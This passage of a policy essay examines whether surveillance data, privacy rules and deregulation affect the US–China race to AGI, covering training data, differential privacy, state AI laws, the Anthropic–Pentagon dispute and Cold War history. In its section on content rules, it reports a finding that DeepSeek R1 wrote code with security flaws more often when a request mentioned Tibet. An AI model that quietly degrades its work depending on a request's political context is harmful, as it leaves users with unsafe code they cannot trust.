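This is the best evidence that government surveillance can help AI companies, but it has limits. The economists inferred each firm's access to data from the number of cameras nearby and did not observe what the police handed over. They counted products but had less evidence of their quality. They also compared Chinese firms only with one another, so their results cannot show how China would have done against the United States with fewer cameras. An earlier version of the paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State*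 (2021), included a model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI promotes growth but also distorts innovation and draws resources away from other uses.

Beraja and colleagues think the same mechanism could work wherever a government holds data that nobody else has, such as health records. Their example is from a democracy, Britain, where the National Health Service signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. They expected that patient data could help Amazon develop commercial products. A government can share such data under strict conditions and without watching its citizens in the street.

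Russia's experience suggests that success in face recognition does not carry over to other kinds of AI. The Moscow company NtechLab won an international face-recognition contest in 2015, ahead of a Google system, and later supplied software for the city's cameras. Yet despite its surveillance, Russia has no company at the frontier of AI. It is short of advanced chips and investment, and many programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's example shows that a country can collect a great deal of surveillance data and still fall far behind, but because of these other problems, it doesn't show that the data are useless.

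### What language models learn from

The race to AGI centres on large language models, which need different data. Developers first train these models to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Google trained one of its Gemma 2 models on about 13 trillion of these pieces, called tokens. According to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the tokens came from sources including web documents, computer code and science articles. A record of who passed through a metro gate would teach such a model almost nothing about writing or programming.

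After this stage, developers improve the model in other ways. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* lists fine-tuning on selected examples, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, or text that AI systems generate. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. When DeepSeek built an early version of its R1 model, it rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and the method needed no information about people's private lives.

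The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Jim Waldo had predicted something like this in *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race* (2019). They argued that data have to be relevant and diverse, and that better algorithms often help more than additional data. Their example was the board game go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself.

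Schneier and Waldo underestimated the value of size. They thought AI research did not need enormous laboratories and that open research would beat secret research, but the leading companies have since spent vast sums on data centres and now publish much less about their methods. Schneier and Waldo were right that surveillance would not supply what the best systems needed.

Governments and companies also hold private text, including messages, medical notes and court files, which could support the case for a Chinese advantage. Some of it would be useful, especially for medicine or law. But Tencent, which owns WeChat and has more access to Chinese people's conversations than almost any other company, did not build China's best language model. In January 2025 DeepSeek, which had grown out of a hedge fund and had no social network, released R1. By mid-February Tencent was testing R1 in WeChat's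 search.

Lanier, Weyl and three colleagues raise a different objection in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), arguing that people would have a reason to supply better data if they were paid for it. AI companies now pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write examples and mark models' answers. A company can pay a lawyer to write down her reasons for rejecting a contract, which a camera cannot record.

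*Messier than Oil*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that shopping and payment data are unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations, because military AI needs data suited to the particular environment in which a weapon has to work. An advantage depends more on which country first cleans and labels data for a given task. Ukraine had collected about two million hours of battlefield drone footage by late 2024, which would be more useful than footage of commuters for training software to recognise a tank.

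### What holds Chinese developers back

Chinese developers say they are behind the US, which suggests that data is not the deciding factor. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives there blamed limited computing power and US export controls. American computing infrastructure was said to be ten to a hundred times larger.

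Other evidence from 2026 supports their view. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the Chinese industry's constraints included access to large-scale computing and capital. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, people who work with Huawei's AI chips repeatedly describe them as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* bases that claim on minutes that neither the founder nor the company had confirmed as genuine.

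Some of these people have an interest in the answer. One analyst in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) suggested that the executives were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips. Blaming censorship in public would also be risky for them, so their silence about it proves little.

The arithmetic of training helps explain why chips matter so much. Training a standard language model takes approximately

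6 × *N* × *D*

calculations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it reads. A developer with a fixed supply of chips who doubles the amount of text has to halve the size of the model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that developers get the best results by increasing both at about the same rate. A government that gave its developers more text but no more chips would therefore help them only if the new text was better than the old.

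Good Chinese text is also harder to find than China's population suggests. Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, while English makes up more than 40%. Much Chinese writing sits inside apps that the archive cannot copy. Chinese developers can use the English pages too, so the shortage matters less, and the most useful text gives neither country much of an advantage.

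Content rules also restrict training data. The 2024 guidance tells developers not to use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, which in China includes some political writing. Chinese companies have still built strong models for mathematics and programming, but censorship may have side effects outside politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time under ordinary conditions and 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause.

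### What assistants and agents record

Personal data may become more valuable as people give AI more of their work. A conversation with an assistant shows what someone wanted and whether the answer satisfied them. An agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, can record every step of a job and the user's corrections.

Training on user data can be useful, as the coding tool Cursor shows. It suggests changes while a programmer types, and its developers retrain the model using data on which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 they reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking its consumer users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The leading developers have not published figures on how much such data improve their best models.

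Data on how people work, such as how an accountant corrects a spreadsheet, come from AI companies' customers, so commercial privacy laws matter most. US federal law in this area is weaker than China's, and American assistants have users all over the world. If weak privacy does help a country build better AI, the United States may already have benefited from it. That is not an argument for police cameras or warrantless searches of people's messages, because they would not give AI companies this kind of data.

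Strict commercial privacy rules can make companies use less data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. Within two years of the GDPR taking effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than one would expect from the American ones. The study covers the years before chatbots and does not measure AI quality. Some of the missing data may have been worthless, but a European developer could reasonably worry about losing the rest.

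### Training on data while protecting them

Engineers can reduce the conflict between privacy and data use with a method called differential privacy. Suppose a company trains a model twice, once with a woman's letter to her doctor among the training data and once without it. Training involves chance, so either attempt could produce many different models. Differential privacy guarantees that including the letter makes no outcome much more likely:

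*P*(outcome with the letter) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(outcome without it) + δ.

The same limit also applies in reverse. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) allows for a tiny chance that the protection fails. To provide this protection, the training program limits how much each passage can change the model, then adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any one letter but leaves patterns that occur in thousands of passages visible.

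Google trained VaultGemma, a small model with a billion parameters, using this method from the start, with an ε of at most 2. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the model would complete about a million passages from its training data word for word or nearly so. They detected no memorised text, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

The protection made the model much less accurate. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy science questions it scored 52% against 71%. Its developers compare it to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Judging by its training settings, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, while Google trained the Gemma 3 model on two trillion. This kind of privacy therefore takes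 a lot of computing power, which China has less of.

Developers can also limit differential privacy to the fine-tuning of an existing model. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues did this with about 20,000 Wikipedia articles the model had never seen. They then asked the model to write articles on particular subjects and used another AI model to check each claim. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct without privacy protection, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The drop at 16 was small enough to be chance. On science topics, the figure fell from 56.1% to about 53.5% at both levels.

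When the private models failed to learn a fact, they tended to make one up instead of leaving it out. That would be dangerous in a hospital, where a model might list a drug in a patient's discharge summary that the patient had never taken. The method suits simpler tasks better, and Google uses it to train the software that suggests the next word on its phone keyboard.

None of the four powers requires developers to train their models this way. A company building a general language model can avoid most of the drawbacks by leaving private records out, since the model can learn to write and program from other text. A hospital that wants a model to learn from its patients' notes has a harder choice, because it needs the private records.

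## How the race argument weakens limits at home

Surveillance data probably do little for the models at the centre of the race to AGI. But a lobbyist can claim that a privacy bill would hand victory to China without proving it, because few legislators can check the claim and none wants to be blamed for losing. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

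### From a rival's freedom to a dropped rule

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks that each country's deregulation encourages the other's and leaves both less safe. The process runs roughly like this:

1. A company or politician says that a rival faces no limits.
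2. They describe a limit at home as a handicap.
3. The government drops the limit, delays it or exempts the security agencies from it.
4. The rival cites this as a reason to loosen its own rules, and the original claim becomes easier to believe.

The claim that Chinese companies face no limits is usually wrong. Abiri notes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) records that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in 2019 that China was not going to break up its own technology companies. China didn't, but it soon began enforcing its competition law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent.

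American companies have often presented limits as handicaps. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that four competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials then made a similar case in a letter. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. A year later, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hurt American companies in the race with China.

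Neither the competition bills nor the privacy bill became law, but the warnings may not be the reason. A House committee approved the privacy bill 53 to 2, but it then stalled, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians feared it would override their state's stronger law. President Joe Biden also rejected the argument about competition, saying in a July 2021 executive order that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

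There is less evidence that the rival then loosens its own rules. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required every provider to get a licence in advance. The final version dropped that requirement and softened one on accuracy, but kept the censorship rules. Abiri thinks the race helps to explain the change, but acknowledges that Beijing's deliberations are secret and the evidence is circumstantial. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, one Chinese participant said that Trump's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one person's account, though it is first-hand.

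Abiri argues that giving up a rule to gain a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rule would have caused a meaningful delay, and the lead brings more security than the rule would have. He doubts that leads last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, though by January 2026 Chinese executives were saying that the gap had widened again. Even so, a lead of a few months may disappear before a government restores the rule it gave up.

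### Zuckerberg and face recognition

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before two Senate committees in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American companies still had to be able to innovate in this area, or "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" (quoted in Transformer).

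The AI Now Institute presents Zuckerberg's position as an objection to consent rules. That is a little unfair because he accepted consent in principle, though he did not say which rules would leave companies enough freedom.

Congress has still passed no law on the subject. It had failed to pass general privacy laws for years before Zuckerberg spoke, so there is no sign that his warning was the reason. Illinois kept its law on face scans, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. In November 2021 the company said it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates, citing public concern and uncertainty about regulation. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims.

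### OpenAI and copyright

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in them, with at least one supporting each proposal. OpenAI asked the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works under fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers have unrestricted access to data and American developers do not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

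Copyright has little to do with surveillance, but OpenAI's reasoning would apply equally well to medical records or private messages, because it implies that any American restriction on data helps China.

Trump accepted the argument. When he launched the plan that July, he said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they used, and that China wasn't doing so. But the plan did not propose changing copyright law, which only Congress can do. Maginnis (2026) notes in *We could win the AI war* that the administration's legislative framework of March 2026 also covered intellectual property, but that it only made recommendations to Congress.

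Courts have so far decided such cases on the ordinary test of fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained models on books, based on how the companies had used the books and what harm the authors had shown. One judge, William Alsup, let the authors continue their case over pirated copies that Anthropic had kept, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The other, Vince Chhabria, called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, because companies that expected to earn so much could find a way to pay authors. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

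### Overriding state AI laws

With no general federal law on AI, states have passed AI laws themselves. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety. Transformer reports that a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but gave a different reason, which was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone would use them in risky settings.

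In their March 2025 submissions to the federal government, OpenAI also complained about a patchwork of state rules, and Google asked for a federal law overriding state laws on the most advanced models. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted lighter rules, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Several Republicans did not want to lose state laws that protected children or musicians.

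Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and calls excessive state regulation an obstacle to winning. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the commerce secretary to list the laws considered too burdensome and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and states' own use of AI.

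An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can override one. States have continued to legislate. California had already passed a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Days after Trump's order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The state finalised the text in early 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

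Both states settled for weaker rules than first proposed, however. California's new law does not require the safety tests that SB 1047 would have imposed. New York legislators had passed a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation, but the state later cut it to $1 million. Companies had lobbied against both bills on several grounds, so it is hard to say how much the argument about China contributed to these changes.

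### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, the limits were in a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks without human control. These terms did not worry the department at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

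That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and the law had not kept up with AI surveillance. Under those terms, for example, the department could have used Claude to turn the location data that agencies buy from brokers into profiles of named people.

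On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

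Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive a label more often associated with foreign adversaries.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin threw out the wider ban on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the department had installed it, and that the government conceded the model was no riskier than any other AI of its kind. She wrote that the government was free to choose another supplier but could not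 punish a critic.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

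The two courts were interpreting different words. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The statute in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority in Washington held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had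 in mind.

On the majority's reading, the government could exclude almost any supplier that builds limits into its software. Anthropic made this point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may use it.

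In this dispute, the government argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic, and officials said no company should have a veto over the armed forces. China was not the central issue. But the demand for "all lawful uses" came with a wider policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. He also described military AI as a race in which speed wins, and said moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that might not do quite what its makers intend.

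Competition between American companies put more direct pressure on Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Even without a foreign rival, a company that insists on limits can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

### Where the argument made a difference

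| Case | Who invoked the race | What happened to the limit | Did the race argument change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Zuckerberg | Congress passed no consent law; the Illinois law survived | No sign that it did |
| Copyright | OpenAI, then Trump | The law is unchanged and courts apply the usual test | No |
| State AI laws | Cruz, the industry and Trump | Senators rejected a ban; the order stands, and so do the state laws | It changed federal policy but did not remove the laws |
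| Anthropic | Hegseth, in his January memorandum | The department excluded a supplier that kept the limits | Partly, by shaping the demand that led to the dispute |

The repeal of Biden's AI order is a clearer example of a limit that was removed. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and the White House said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said a week later that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign and had other objections to the order, so he might well have revoked it even without a race.

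This record may understate the argument's influence because it covers only public disputes. It omits, for example, a senator who decides not to propose a privacy bill after hearing that it would help China. The record could also overstate the influence, since companies opposed regulation long before anyone spoke of an AI race and would have found other arguments.

### When rules do slow development

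Supporters of racing are right that some rules take time. If regulators had to approve every new model, and each approval took as long as Ernie Bot's, an American company six months ahead of China could lose its whole lead while waiting. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

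Complying with fifty different state laws could also cost more than complying with one federal law, especially for a new company that cannot afford lawyers for every state. And a law that California imposes on companies based there can affect people across the country who had no say in it. These are good reasons for a national standard, but the 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from regulating before Congress had written one.

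Abiri replies that well-designed rules can speed companies up. In a British scheme that let companies test financial products under a regulator's supervision, permission to sell the products came 40% faster than usual. The US drug regulator's median time for reviewing a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines and gave the regulator more money. He also cites IBM's claim that better records of where data came from more than halved the time it needed to clear data for use.

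These examples are weaker than he suggests. The British and American cases compare a fast regulator with a slow one, but a developer deciding whether to support a new AI law wants to compare it with no law at all. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and it sells software for managing AI. The figures show that governments can reduce the cost of regulation, but not that they can eliminate it.

How much a limit slows AI development depends on what it restricts. Compulsory approval before release could delay a model by months. Requiring developers to publish a safety plan takes some staff time. Neither a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans nor a warrant rule for searching their messages would delay training. The race argument is therefore strongest against licences for developers and weakest against limits on what the government may do to its own citizens.

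Limits on the government's use of AI can still hamper spies and soldiers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of vital software keeps control over its lawful uses. A commander doesn't want to discover in battle that a program won't carry out a command. Anthropic's position also faces a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. People who share Anthropic's concerns could accept this objection and ask Congress to write the two limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every future president.

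Maginnis, a retired army officer who wants the United States to win the race, has a similar reason for wanting Congress to act. He supports Trump's December order and the pace of American investment in AI, but he fears that America will build China's "architecture of control" itself while trying to defeat China. He therefore wants binding federal rules on human oversight, privacy and due process.

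### Three ways competition could shape American values

Many supporters of a race assume that American values will spread if American technology wins. Drexel, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, thinks this is only one of three ways competition with China might affect the values built into AI.

Drexel calls the most familiar model breakaway dominance. In this model, a country that gains a large technological lead also gains economic and cultural influence, as Britain did after its industrial revolution, and its values spread. Officials who believe this have little reason to think about values now, and they see every domestic limit as a delay. Drexel doubts that either country can get far enough ahead, because Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months. He also points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, though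 many of the weapons' developers had expected it to last.

Drexel's second model is encoded values. Designers build moral and political choices into a technology, and those choices spread if a country sells the technology widely enough. China does this deliberately through its rules on "core socialist values". Drexel thinks the United States has been much less deliberate, and that American AI may already be weakening democracy through deepfakes and political manipulation. On this model, limits on surveillance are part of what an American company offers foreign buyers, so a government that punishes a supplier for keeping those limits damages the product its own country is selling.

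In the third model, emergent control regimes, rivals gradually develop shared rules for a dangerous technology, and the country that proposes workable rules first gains influence. Drexel's example is President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency. The speech also made the United States look responsible and pushed the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors for other countries.

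Drexel thinks that all three models may be partly true, but that Washington pays too much attention to dominance. He wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like. The history of the internet supports him. American engineers designed it to resist central control, yet China turned it into a system of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. If values don't automatically survive in a technology, a country that removes its own limits to win the race cannot count on victory to restore those limits.

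Drexel offers less evidence that foreign buyers will pay for democratic values. He concedes that China's low prices give it an advantage in poorer countries. A city choosing a traffic system may care more about price than about who can search the footage.

### Civil rights and spying in the Cold War

Rivalry can also strengthen liberty when a government wants to show that it is better than its opponent. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak argues that this happened in the United States after 1945. Soviet newspapers reported lynchings and segregation in detail, and American diplomats complained that these stories were reducing support for the United States in Asia and Africa.

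In December 1952 the US Justice Department argued in a brief for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated schools, that racial discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt America's faith in democracy. The court ruled against segregation in May 1954, and Voice of America soon broadcast the news abroad. When Eisenhower sent troops to protect black pupils at a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957, he told the country on television that its enemies were "gloating over this incident".

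The Cold War was not the main cause of these changes. Black Americans had organised and gone to court against segregation for decades, and the *Brown* opinion does not mention the Soviet Union. But foreign criticism gave presidents who might have preferred to wait a reason to act. Dudziak also finds that this pressure limited reform, because officials cared most about discrimination that foreigners noticed. Officials also silenced some critics. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of the singer Paul Robeson, who had criticised American racism while abroad, and did not return it for eight years.

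The US government used its rivalry with the Soviet Union to justify spying on Americans. General James Doolittle's secret 1954 report to Eisenhower argued that, against an enemy bent on world domination, "hitherto acceptable norms of human conduct do not apply". The report was about covert operations, mostly abroad, but intelligence agencies applied similar reasoning at home. Between 1953 and 1973, the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States. The National Security Agency obtained copies of millions of telegrams. In 1956, the FBI began a programme to disrupt the American Communist Party, which it later extended to civil rights and anti-war groups.

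The rivalry helped Martin Luther King's cause by making the government concerned for its reputation abroad, but it also exposed him to surveillance. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy let the FBI tap King's phones because the bureau claimed that one of King's advisers was a Communist. The FBI later sent King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself.

Publicity explains much of the difference. Segregation embarrassed the United States because foreigners could see segregated schools, whereas phone taps were hidden from them. In a competition over AI, an American president may likewise want to show the world fair elections and independent courts while intelligence agencies secretly use AI to search Americans' messages. Supporters of racing cannot rely on the desire to look better than China to restrain secret surveillance.

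Congress eventually limited the spying while the Soviet Union was still a nuclear rival, and the United States did not lose the Cold War as a result. After press reports and a burglary at an FBI office exposed some of these programmes, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created the surveillance court to rule on the agencies' requests for warrants.

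## Whether China and Russia are racing

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was building nuclear weapons to match America's. It is much less clear that China or Russia is racing to AGI, although the fourth premise of the case for racing depends on it.

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals' progress. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having the atomic bomb that Manhattan Project scientists had feared. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of those scientists later blamed their lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. It argues that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI too. But in July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviets tested one the following month.

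### What would count as evidence

Most governments that fund AI want economic growth or better weapons, so a country's enthusiasm for AI does not show that it is racing to AGI. Some evidence is more specific.

| Test | Strong evidence of a race to AGI | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The state pays for a project to build AGI | The state subsidises AI in general |
| Computing power | The state gathers the best chips into one project | Companies build data centres for their customers |
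| Secrecy | The state classifies research, or leading laboratories stop releasing models | Companies keep trade secrets |
| Movement | Researchers may not leave the country | Officials advise them not to visit a rival |
| Stated aims | Leaders say they must reach AGI first | Leaders say they want to be strong in AI |

Whether a country's companies are racing is a separate question from whether its government is, because a company can race to AGI while its government mainly wants robots in factories. A government could also race in secret, but a project that needed hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would be hard to hide from satellites or chipmakers.

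### The United States

American leaders talk as if they are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The Trump administration promises to win. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote.

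Private companies hold most of the money and chips, and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Several say openly that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. The companies publish less of their research than before, but they sell their best models to customers around the world, and their researchers are free to leave.

In the summer of 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China even as it published a plan called "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out. The government later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

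Trump's advisers also disagree about what they are trying to win. Transformer quotes White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant a world that ran on American rather than Chinese technology. That goal gives the government a reason to sell chips to China. This evidence suggests that American companies are racing to AGI, while their government talks about a race but only sometimes acts as if it were in one.

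### Why China may not be racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (2026 edition, quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds that people in China mostly don't describe AI in those terms. He means a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance, not ordinary competition over chips and sales.

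China's official plans mostly support his view. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but it did not define this as reaching AGI first. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's most detailed AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It sets adoption targets instead, including more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

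Transformer also reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI has to interact with the physical world and doubts that larger language models will achieve it. If the government accepted his view, it would have less reason to concentrate all its chips in one data centre.

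A country that expected AGI to bring decisive power would also be unlikely to give rivals its latest work. China's leading developers do this when they release open-weight models, though a company that is behind may release them to win users.

However, some of this evidence may show only that China *cannot* race in the American way. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and less money. If chips became plentiful, Chinese developers might make that bet.

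### Evidence that it is

Chinese companies say they want AGI. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the company's main objective, and that September he said AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba has promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which makes Chinese ambitions look smaller. Alibaba would have been a fairer comparison, though American companies still spend far more.

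The Chinese state is also funding AI, but through a large industrial policy rather than a project to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a government announcement of one trillion yuan for AI and robotics. That figure comes from a venture capital fund announced in March 2025, which was to raise the money over 20 years, largely from local governments and private investors, and spend some of it on other technologies such as hydrogen energy.

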